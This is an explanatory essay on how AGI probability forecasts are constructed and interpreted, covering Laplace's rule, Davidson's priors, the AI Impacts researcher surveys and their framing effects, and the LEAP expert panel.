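# How AGI probability estimates are built, revised and presented to the public

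## What an AGI probability says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Researchers, forecasting websites and the heads of AI companies publish estimates of when it will exist, known as timelines. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the middle estimate for AGI was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the American policy institute RAND. Headlines present the 2033 estimate as "a 50% chance of AGI by 2033".

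Before anyone can agree or disagree with that phrase, they need to know what would count as AGI, whether "by 2033" means the start of the year or its end, what the forecaster assumes about the world in the meantime, and whose belief the number expresses. It matters whose belief it is because nobody can measure the chance of AGI the way competent physicists can measure an isotope's half-life and get the same answer. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report by Tom Davidson for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes its probabilities as "reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances". Two careful people can give 20% and 70% without either having made an arithmetic mistake.

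The outcome won't quite settle their disagreement. If AGI arrives in 2031, the person at 70% did better, but events with a 20% chance do happen one time in five. Observers can check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, but they need many forecasts with known outcomes to do so. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of such a record among the field's main weaknesses.

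### The curve behind the number

A complete timeline gives, for every year, the probability that the milestone will have happened by then. These probabilities form a curve (a cumulative distribution) that can rise or stay flat but never fall. It need not reach 100%, because AGI may never arrive. The figures people quote all come from this curve. The median is the date at which it crosses 50%, and the lower and upper quartiles are the dates at which it crosses 25% and 75%. The chance that the milestone happens in a particular year is the curve's height at the end of that year minus its height at the start.

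In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord examines a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo was predicting when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a milestone forecasters abbreviate to TED-AI. Ord divided Kokotajlo's probability curve into American presidential terms. Kokotajlo has since revised the forecast, but it is still a useful example of how to read one.

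| Term ending in | Chance during the term | Chance by the end of the term |
|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| Later | 24% | |

Kokotajlo's median forecast for the milestone was 2030, with a lower quartile in 2028 and an upper quartile around the end of 2036. The single most likely year (the mode) was 2028, although he gave only a 27% chance that the milestone would come by then. He gave an 80% chance that it would come between 2027 and some point after 2050.

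So a median of 2030 is a poor guide to what Kokotajlo expected to see in 2030. If the 35% for the second term is spread evenly, each year of the term has about a 9% chance. Ord complains that listeners take "four years" to mean three to five, and that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start saying that nothing has happened. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's organization, the AI Futures Project, objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had compared its old modal year with newer medians and reported the gap as a delay. On the curve above, the mode and the median are two years apart, so the same comparison would show a two-year "delay" even if the forecast had not changed.

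An average date would be a worse summary than a median. The short post *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* (2026) points out that if a forecaster puts any probability on AGI never arriving, the average is infinite or undefined, unless it covers only the futures in which AGI does arrive. The median is still a date as long as "never" gets less than half the probability, though that date can be extremely distant. Davidson's central estimate in 2021 was a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, which puts his median after 2100.

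### What would have to exist

The predicted date of AGI depends on how AGI is defined. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines it in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make "most". Davidson's stricter definition requires programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than hiring the human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes a 1997 definition from writing on international security, which requires AI that rivals the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used wherever military or industrial work would otherwise need a human mind.

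A 2023 paper by Google DeepMind researchers uses five levels instead of a single threshold, and grades how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it covers. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a system can qualify under this scheme without consciousness or a body. It also doesn't have to be on sale, since legal or safety concerns may keep a capable system off the market. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues drew on psychology to split general intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning and memory. They took a well-educated adult as the standard and scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%.

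Some forecasters choose a milestone by its consequences. "Transformative AI", as Holden Karnofsky defined it in 2016, means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Others choose something narrow enough to track, such as the Automated Coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Definitions based on an underlying mechanism of intelligence are of little use to forecasters. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that nobody can compute or verify most of the proposed mechanisms, so nobody could say when the event had occurred. It also objects that checklists of abilities are never complete.

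Even the phrase "human-level" has no fixed meaning. People differ in education, culture and the tools available to them, and there is no agreed set of tasks on which to compare them with a machine. For these reasons, *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) treats the phrase as a sociological comparison and rejects it as a definition. The choice of human greatly affects the standard, since a typical worker is easier to match than the best expert in each field. The same term can also be defined by different standards. In the large surveys of AI researchers, "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) means machines that beat human workers at every task, but Sarma and colleagues also give an older, easier definition, under which machines need only do most professions as well as a typical human.

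AGI has already arrived by the loosest standards. Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that some current models are a kind of AGI. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), her reason is that the company's model Claude codes about as well as its top engineers. Ord sets the bar a little higher but concedes that the point is debatable. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it plainly from the valley and plan for it, but no single step on the way up takes them inside. More testing does not necessarily settle whether a model is AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a dispute in 2023, when a research team announced that it had seen "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. The two sides largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about whether to call it general intelligence.

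Forecasting websites avoid this problem by writing resolution criteria, the conditions that decide whether an event has happened. These criteria define AGI more narrowly, and a narrower definition is easier to meet, so Sarma and colleagues think that dates from these websites are probably earlier than dates from surveys with broader definitions.

### Capability, deployment and social change

Two people can share a definition of AGI and still forecast different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. In the first, some system has the capability, probably inside the company that built it. In the second, people build the capability into widely used products and ways of working. In the third, society begins to change, with effects on productivity, jobs or national security large enough to measure.

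Computer scientists mostly forecast the first stage and economists the last. A researcher can therefore predict AGI by 2030 while an economist predicts no major effect on labor until 2045, and both can be right. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. This shows that the gap between stages can be long, but it is weak evidence that the gap will be long for AI. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own rollout.

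If a social change requires AGI, a consistent person cannot give it a higher probability by 2035 than AGI itself. Differences between people's forecasts are harder to interpret. Ord's median is 2038, eight years after Kokotajlo's, but Ord is forecasting AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. The eight-year gap may reflect both real disagreement and different targets. In the 2026 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord lists using the same words to forecast very different things among the 14 errors he meets most often.

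Many disputes remain after people agree on terms. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organizations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even then.

Forecasters' overall probabilities can also differ because they expect different conditions. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2033 a 60% chance if investment in AI keeps growing and a 20% chance if it slumps, and puts 75% on continued growth. The overall figure is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%. A colleague could agree with both conditional forecasts but expect a slump, and so reach a much lower overall figure. The two conditional figures are more useful to a government than the 50%, because they show how the chance of AGI varies with investment, which people can influence. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to publish more conditional forecasts, under different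 assumptions about investment, strategy and diplomacy. Their own analysis largely assumes that present trends in investment and progress continue.

### How a probability moves

Bayes' rule governs how a belief should respond to evidence. Write H for the hypothesis that AGI arrives by 2033 and E for some piece of evidence. Then

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AGI will arrive by 2033. She thinks the chance that AI will complete a software project of several weeks unaided by some set date is 80% if AGI is coming by 2033 and 40% if it is not, which makes her overall probability 60%. If AI completes the project by then, her estimate for AGI rises to 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.6, or 67%. If it does not, her estimate falls to 25%. The rise depends on the ratio of 80% to 40%. An impressive result that she thought equally likely either way should not change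 her estimate.

People forget the second branch, in which the forecaster changes the estimate because something failed to happen. The passing of time can have the same effect, even without new research. Suppose January 2029 comes without the AI that Kokotajlo had in mind. He would have to drop the 28% he gave to its arriving by then and rescale the remaining 72% to 100%. His probability that it arrives by January 2033 would then fall from 63% to (63 − 28)/72, or about 49%.

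The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace supplied the simplest version of this. He asked how confident a person should be of tomorrow's sunrise if all they know is that the sun has risen every day so far, and he promptly turned the answer into a wager over five thousand years of mornings, as the philosopher John Norton recounts. Applied to AGI, his rule of succession treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. At the outset every value of that chance, from 0 to 1, is equally likely. Bayes' rule then does the rest. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next year also fails is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, chain such terms together to cover a longer stretch. For m further years the chance of no success is

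(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

because everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. The chance of at least one success is what remains, m/(n + m + 1).

Most accounts date AI research to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If 1956 is the first trial, 65 trials had failed by the end of 2020, and 16 remained until the end of 2036. The chance of AGI by 2036 was then 16/82, about 20%. If 2026 ends without AGI, 71 trials will have failed and ten will remain, which gives 10/82, about 12%. Most of that drop comes from the shorter window. With only the 65 failures up to 2020, a ten-year window would have had a chance of 10/76, about 13%, so the six extra failures account for about one percentage point. They have a larger effect on the median date, which becomes twelve years later, moving from 2086 to 2098, because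 after n failures this rule gives an even chance that success takes more than another n + 1 years.

### Davidson's correction

Neither 20% nor 12% is a serious forecast, and Davidson began with Laplace's rule to show its flaws. Applied at the start of AGI research, before any failures, the rule gives the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. They had good reason to expect less, since ambitious research projects rarely succeed at once. The rule ignores that knowledge, and taking decades of failure into account only partly corrects for this. Davidson makes the same case more briefly in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, and adds that the rule would have given the London skyscraper known as the Gherkin a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year.

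The choice of time unit also distorts the result. The chance of AGI in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly trials. Sevilla and Erdil found a formula that does not depend on the unit: after T years without success, the chance of success in the next t years is t/(T + t). For AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020, this gives 16/81, still about 20%. They warn that their version is as overconfident as Laplace's when there was good reason from the start to expect a long wait.

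Davidson replaced the 50% chance for the first year with a believable figure. If the first-year chance is 1/F, and the forecaster otherwise learns from failure as in Laplace's rule, the chance of success within m years after n failures is m/(F + n + m − 1). Setting F to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson chose 300, which gives a 16/380 chance, or about 4%, of AGI by 2036. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an otherwise helpful guide to the report, gives 4% as the first-year chance, which is more than ten times too high.

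Davidson arrived at 1/300 by looking at several groups of cases that AGI might belong to. He listed 11 goals that serious scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years, and allowed for having picked only successes. He also considered how rarely a technology transforms work and society, which suggested a first-year chance below 1/130. His best data were on notable mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in any given year, but he doubted that proving a theorem resembles building AGI. He thought all of these arguments were fairly weak and would have accepted anything from 1/1000 to 1/100.

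The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. A year in which the field doubles in size should surely count for more than a year of stagnation. So besides calendar years, Davidson tried counting each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial, and separately each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system to date. Researchers and computing power were both growing fast, so these units gave many more trials before 2036. The central estimate rose from 4% with calendar years to 8% with research effort and 15% with computing power. The three estimates differ only because of a judgment about what drives progress, and no data set could have told him which unit was correct. By his own account, he used intuition to set the starting weights, giving 30% to each unit and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. The result was about 8%, and other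 choices he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

That 8% estimate dates from the end of 2020, when the largest training run Davidson knew of was GPT-3's, which cost about $4.6 million. He asked what a person should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. He deliberately left out how capable the systems were, and thought that this made his near-term figures too high, because the best AI of the day was nowhere near AGI. He meant the result as a starting point for further updating. By Bayes' rule, raising the probability from 8% to 50% would require the evidence since then to be about 11.5 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it does not.

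## The survey of AI researchers and its two dates

Davidson deliberately made the estimate without considering how capable AI systems had become. A survey can include that knowledge by asking the people who build and study them. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the longest series of such surveys, starting in 2016, and published the latest round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task by 2042 and of being able to take over every occupation by 2098. The researchers answered in December 2024, before they could see the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

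The 56-year gap between the two dates is very odd, because a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job. The gap was even larger in every earlier round. The 2023 round is the best place to look for the cause, because *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes it in enough detail for a reader to trace how each answer affects the final date.

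### The sample and the two questions

Grace and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences and in one leading AI journal. They gathered about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066, of which 18,459 worked. In October 2023, 2,778 people responded, or 15% of those with working addresses. The researchers offered each participant $50 because a pilot had shown that payment substantially increased replies. They gave most questions to random subsets of respondents to keep the survey to about 15 minutes. They obtained 1,714 usable forecasts for the task milestone and 774 for the occupation milestone.

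The task milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The occupation milestone, full automation of labor (FAOL), arrives when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines could do them better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions included instructions to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." Surgery would therefore count as automatable once someone could build a machine that did it better for less money, even if no hospital bought one.

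Summaries often lose these details. Sarma and colleagues describe HLMI as machines outperforming humans at every task, which omits the condition about cost. They also write that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's wording rules out that requirement, so it can't explain why the FAOL date is so much later.

### From three answers to one date

Each respondent supplied three points on a probability curve. Half of them, chosen at random, got the fixed-years format and gave the chance that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half got the fixed-probabilities format and gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. (For FAOL the longest fixed period was 50 years. The mismatch began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and the researchers kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.)

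The researchers then fitted a gamma distribution, a standard type of smooth curve, to each person's three points. For every future year, they averaged the heights of all the curves. The headline date is the year when this average reaches 50%.

Three invented respondents show how this works. Their answers happen to lie exactly on gamma curves, so the fitting step changes nothing.

| | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years | Reaches 50% after |
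|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 75% | 94% | 10 years |
| Ben | 21% | 37% | 60% | 30 years |
| Chloe | 3% | 7% | 13% | 200 years |
| Average curve | 25% | 40% | 56% | 31 years |

The survey would report 31 years. Averaging the three people's 50% dates would give 80 years, because Chloe's 200 would pull up the average. That method would not work on the real answers, because some respondents wrote "never", which the researchers recorded as 100 million years. The mean answer for the 50% date of FAOL was about 784,000 years. Averaging the heights of the curves avoids this problem, since nobody can give a probability below 0% or above 100%.

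The combined date also depends much more on how many people doubt that the milestone will come this century than on how strongly they doubt it. If Chloe changes her estimate from 200 years to 2,000, the combined date moves only from 31 years to 36. If Ben instead changes his estimate to 200 years, matching Chloe's, it moves to 84.

Tom Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data for AI Impacts to find out which of these steps matter. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), he notes that a gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters and so cannot generally pass through three points. Some fits were terrible. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Yet when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that matched every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed, apparently because most of the original fits were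 acceptable.

The method of combining respondents' answers mattered more. Adamczewski tried using the median probability for each year instead of the average, which produced a steeper curve, with lower probabilities in the early years and higher ones later. He used the median for his own summary but had very low confidence that it was an improvement, and there doesn't seem to be a decisive argument either way. A confident minority can raise the average for the near term, but how confident they are doesn't affect the median.

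### How the dates moved

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Portfolio gives 2059 as the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the 2022 survey, while the published paper gives 2060. The difference may be due to AI Impacts' plan to use Adamczewski's code for later rounds of the survey.

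The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey also drew on six venues, up from two in 2022, so a change in the sample could have produced the shift. Grace and colleagues checked this by comparing 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences with those who had not. The two groups' HLMI dates differed by about three months and their FAOL dates by about six years, so the new venues explain very little of the 13-year HLMI shift or the 48-year FAOL shift. The researchers also analyzed the half of the sample with fixed probabilities, using a significance test that discounts extreme answers, and estimated the HLMI shift at about 12 years, with a confidence interval from roughly 8 to 17.

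So opinion did change, but much less about specific tasks. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both asked about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a best-selling novel. On average, the expected dates for these tasks moved one year earlier, though eleven moved later. Part of the difference is that researchers already expected most of the tasks within a decade, which left less room for the dates to move. Even so, the 13-year shift mostly reflects a new view of the distant future, about which respondents had the least evidence.

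The predicted wait for HLMI, counted from the date of each survey, has fallen from 45 years to 18, so these surveys do not support the old joke that AGI is always 20 years away.

### Why the two milestones are decades apart

The gap goes back to the first survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the 2017 paper on the 2016 round, called the two questions "logically similar" and reported that the average forecast for FAOL reached 50% only after 122 years. The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* discussed the gap under the heading "Framing effect of HLMI vs FAOL". A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording or format of a question. The journal version uses a neutral heading about "differences" instead, and its authors write that they do not know the cause. They offer several possibilities, most of which can be tested at least roughly with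 the data.

The curve fitting is not to blame, because the gap is there in the raw answers. Adamczewski lists the median responses in the 2023 survey:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

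The averaging does affect the size of the gap. In the published forecasts, HLMI reaches a 10% chance in 2027 and FAOL in 2037, a gap of ten years that grows to 69 years at 50%. When Adamczewski reran the original method, HLMI reached 80% in 2110 and FAOL in 2843. Ben's change of mind illustrated the reason. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents who gave FAOL a probability near zero and another who gave it near 100%. The average reaches 50% around when the two clusters balance, so the 50% date of 2116 poorly describes what a typical researcher believes.

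A difference in the instructions might also contribute. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents who were thinking about FAOL were free to allow for wars, economic collapse or a ban on AI. This could explain a small gap, but the numbers are much too far apart. For the risk of disruption alone to cut a 30% chance within 20 years to 2%, respondents would have to think it about 93% likely that some disaster would stop progress in that time. (This treats the two medians as if they came from one person, so it is only a rough check.)

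The order of the questions is a more likely explanation for the gap. Before the FAOL group reached the main question, they estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate a date for it. The HLMI group was not asked these questions first. It is easy to agree that machines will soon do "every task" without picturing any particular task, and harder after trying to think of the job that would be most difficult to automate. The occupations people named most often were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences, so many of them were thinking of work close to their own. It is unknown how many years this added, because everyone in the FAOL group answered the questions in the same order. Asking half of them only the final question would have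 measured the effect.

HLMI covers every task, including a surgeon's work of taking responsibility, noticing when a plan has stopped making sense and dealing with a frightened family. Respondents may still think of a job as more than a collection of tasks. Their forecasts are hard to reconcile even for single jobs. In the 2023 results, HLMI comes before the full automation of surgeons and of AI researchers. Taken literally, this means that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people while still being unable to do what a surgeon does. Different groups of respondents gave these answers, so no individual need have contradicted themselves. But the results suggest that the word "occupation" leads people to give later dates even when they are not thinking about the last job to be automated.

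They may also have read "every task" loosely. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of people at three AI conferences, who estimated when AI could automate given shares of the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median estimates gave an even chance that AI could automate 90% of these tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years, so the step from 90% to 99% was expected to take another 25 years. If people asked about HLMI pictured nearly all tasks, and people asked about FAOL pictured the most difficult job, their answers would differ by several decades without anyone changing their view of AI.

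I think the lead-in questions and the loose reading of "every task" explain most of the gap between the two dates, though we can't prove this from the survey.

If that is right, the gap of 56 or 69 years reflects how unsettled researchers' opinions are, and we can infer little from it about how long society would have between the two events.

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they joined it. Extending each answer at a constant pace gave a median of 19 more years to reach that level, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This supports the earlier date only weakly, because it is unclear how many areas would have to reach human level before machines could do everything.

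Most people who cite the survey use only the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the preprint and found seven that reported either milestone. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both HLMI and FAOL. He concluded that readers will remember a single number whatever the researchers do, so he pooled the two sets of answers with equal weight. His version gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling stops people from picking the date they like, but the resulting median matches neither group's answers, and Adamczewski himself had only moderate confidence in it. He also reported the spread of opinion, which is more useful. For 2048, a quarter of respondents gave full automation less than a 1% chance and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

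### Fixed years against fixed probabilities

The format of the question changes the estimated date even when the milestone stays the same. In 2023, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50% date for HLMI 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. The published date of 2047 combines these two answers, about 2057 and about 2040. Sarma and colleagues say that framing within one definition can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, slightly less than the 17-year gap here.

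The researchers assigned the formats at random, so a difference in who answered is very unlikely to explain the gap. The fixed-years format also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. The rounds can still be compared because each used both formats, and even the 34-year answer in 2023 was sooner than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. The calendar date is much less secure, because using only one format would have produced a result 17 years away from the other, with equally good grounds.

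A survey on a different subject provides a check on whether this always happens. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, used the same two formats to ask 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have experiences of its own, such as seeing or feeling pain. With fixed dates, the researchers' median probability was 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. With fixed probabilities, their median years were 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. For 2100, the fixed dates again drew the lower probability, 70% against 90%. Near 2034, the two formats gave similar answers, and if anything the fixed dates drew slightly higher probabilities.

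After fitting a curve to each person's answers, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the formats in the median forecasts (p = .882), whereas the AI Impacts surveys had found a large effect. The format may still matter, because the studies differed in topic and fitting method. Dreksler and colleagues also warn that people in the fixed-probabilities format could not answer "never", which may have made their dates too early. That cannot fully explain the effect on HLMI forecasts, because respondents there could and did write "never". But asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% might still lead people to assume that it will.

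### Who replied, and whether they can forecast

Because 85% of the people contacted did not take part, the sample could be unrepresentative. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that a 15% response rate is normal or better for a contact list this long, citing an analysis that would predict about 10%. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Only about one in ten said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had barely thought about those effects gave the same median risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe as everyone else.

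These are good replies to the charge that worried researchers flooded the survey, but they concern the answers about risk, and a sample that is sound on risk can still be biased on dates. Grace and colleagues compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. People in Asia were also less likely to reply, and respondents who had studied there as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Both imbalances probably make the published date a little late, although most of the characteristics they checked had no significant link with people's forecasts.

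The most important people missing from the survey may be those at the leading AI companies. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies (10%), of which 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. Its researchers think the survey probably under-represents staff at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it takes its names. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found the academics more skeptical of explosive growth than those at the companies. Portfolio mentions a similar divide in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose median expert expected far less progress than the heads of the leading companies did.

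A survey of company staff would not necessarily be more accurate. They know more about unreleased systems, but they also chose to work there, and many stand to gain if AI advances quickly. Self-selection can have a large effect on forecast dates. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found earlier and more confident forecasts at a conference devoted to human-level AI than at two general ones. Volunteers in a 2025 forecasting exercise gave a median date of 2030 for HLMI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The exercise's definition covered only cognitive tasks, excluding work such as plumbing and surgery. This makes the milestone easier to reach, so selection accounts for only part of the gap between 2030 and 2042.

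None of these groups has a record of correct AGI forecasts. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that experts have often predicted badly in their own fields. The answers are also so far apart that most of them must be wrong. Grace defends the survey in the *FAQ* by arguing that governments cannot avoid guessing, since any decision to regulate AI or leave it alone depends on some view of what is coming. She prefers the stated guesses of thousands of informed people to one official's unstated guess, and recommends treating the results as rough estimates.

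Another argument for surveying a crowd is that averaging tends to cancel out individual errors when some people guess too early and others too late for unrelated reasons. Averaging does not remove an error that most respondents share, and a larger sample would not have brought the 17-year and 34-year answers any closer together.

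## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025, partly to address two problems with the AI Impacts surveys. AI Impacts contacts a new list of researchers for each survey, so when the average date moves, it has to work out whether people changed their minds or different people replied. Its respondents also lose nothing by answering carelessly, because nobody scores their forecasts. In LEAP, the same people answer five or six questions about AI roughly every month, and accurate forecasters can win prizes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes the design and the first three rounds of questions, called waves.

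### Who answers, and for what reward

The first three waves drew on 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The experts were 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The Institute wanted experts a government might consult, so it looked for highly cited authors, contributors to leading AI models and research staff at think tanks. It also let invitees recommend others, and asked them to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

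Of the 4,013 people on the four lists of experts used for invitations, only 280 (7%) completed a survey in the first three waves. The other experts joined through other routes, such as recommendations. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement long interested in the risks of AI, made up 14% of the target group but 28% of first-wave respondents. Staff of the top AI companies made up 18% of the target group and 8% of first-wave respondents.

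Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to the answers of under-represented groups, and their main results hardly changed. But the company staff who joined may still think differently from those who declined, and weighting can't rule this out. Several panelists also skip questions on which they have inside information, so the panel can miss answers from the people who know most.

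Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, or about $167 per survey, and superforecasters receive half that. Members of the public receive $8 per survey. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. Panelists also explain their answers in writing, and the best explanations earn prizes.

The accuracy prizes depend on scoring rules under which people do best, on average, by saying what they believe. For a yes-or-no event, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a panelist privately believes that an event has an 80% chance. If she says so, her expected penalty is

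0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.16

Under squared-error scoring, a panelist who believes an event is 80% likely minimizes her expected penalty by forecasting 80%. Her expected penalty is 0.16 if she says 80%, 0.20 if she says 100%, and 0.25 if she says 50%. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for the top scorers can undermine this incentive to report honestly, because an extreme forecast may improve a person's chance of coming first. Timing is a greater difficulty for AGI forecasts, since the prizes only work if the outcome arrives while the panelists are around to collect them.

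### Letting the panel decide whether AGI exists

LEAP put its AGI question in Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this, assuming that it happened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI meant a commercially available AI system that met two conditions:

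- In every mainly non-physical occupation, across all sectors, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. The comparison is with how people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

This milestone is easier to reach in some ways than HLMI in the AI Impacts surveys, which also covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. It is harder in other ways, because the system has to be on sale and has to beat very good workers in every relevant occupation. A single occupation where it falls short would delay the milestone. The comparison is fixed at 2025 so that the standard doesn't rise as workers get better with AI's help.

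A footnote in the same announcement describes the milestone differently, as the first year when a commercial system beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Outperforming the best person in a field is much harder than outperforming someone at the 90th percentile. Anyone who quotes the panel's date should use the longer definition.

No statistical agency measures whether AI outperforms the 90th percentile of lawyers, accountants and other desk workers. A panel vote would at least produce an answer against which to score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, one of the Institute's researchers, gives another reason for a vote. Even if a panelist will call AI progress rapid whatever happens, Karger would find it useful to hear that panelist's forecast of what the other experts will say, and the Institute can reward the panelist for getting it right.

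The drawback is that panelists have to forecast the panel's verdict as well as AI progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, shows how much this can matter. A panelist might give rapid progress a 23% chance and think the panel would recognize it 90% of the time, but would wrongly announce it 20% of the time if progress had not been rapid. Her forecast that the panel will announce rapid progress should then be 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%, well above the 23% she started with. The distortion is smaller for high probabilities. With the same two rates, someone who gives AGI an 80% chance should answer 76%.

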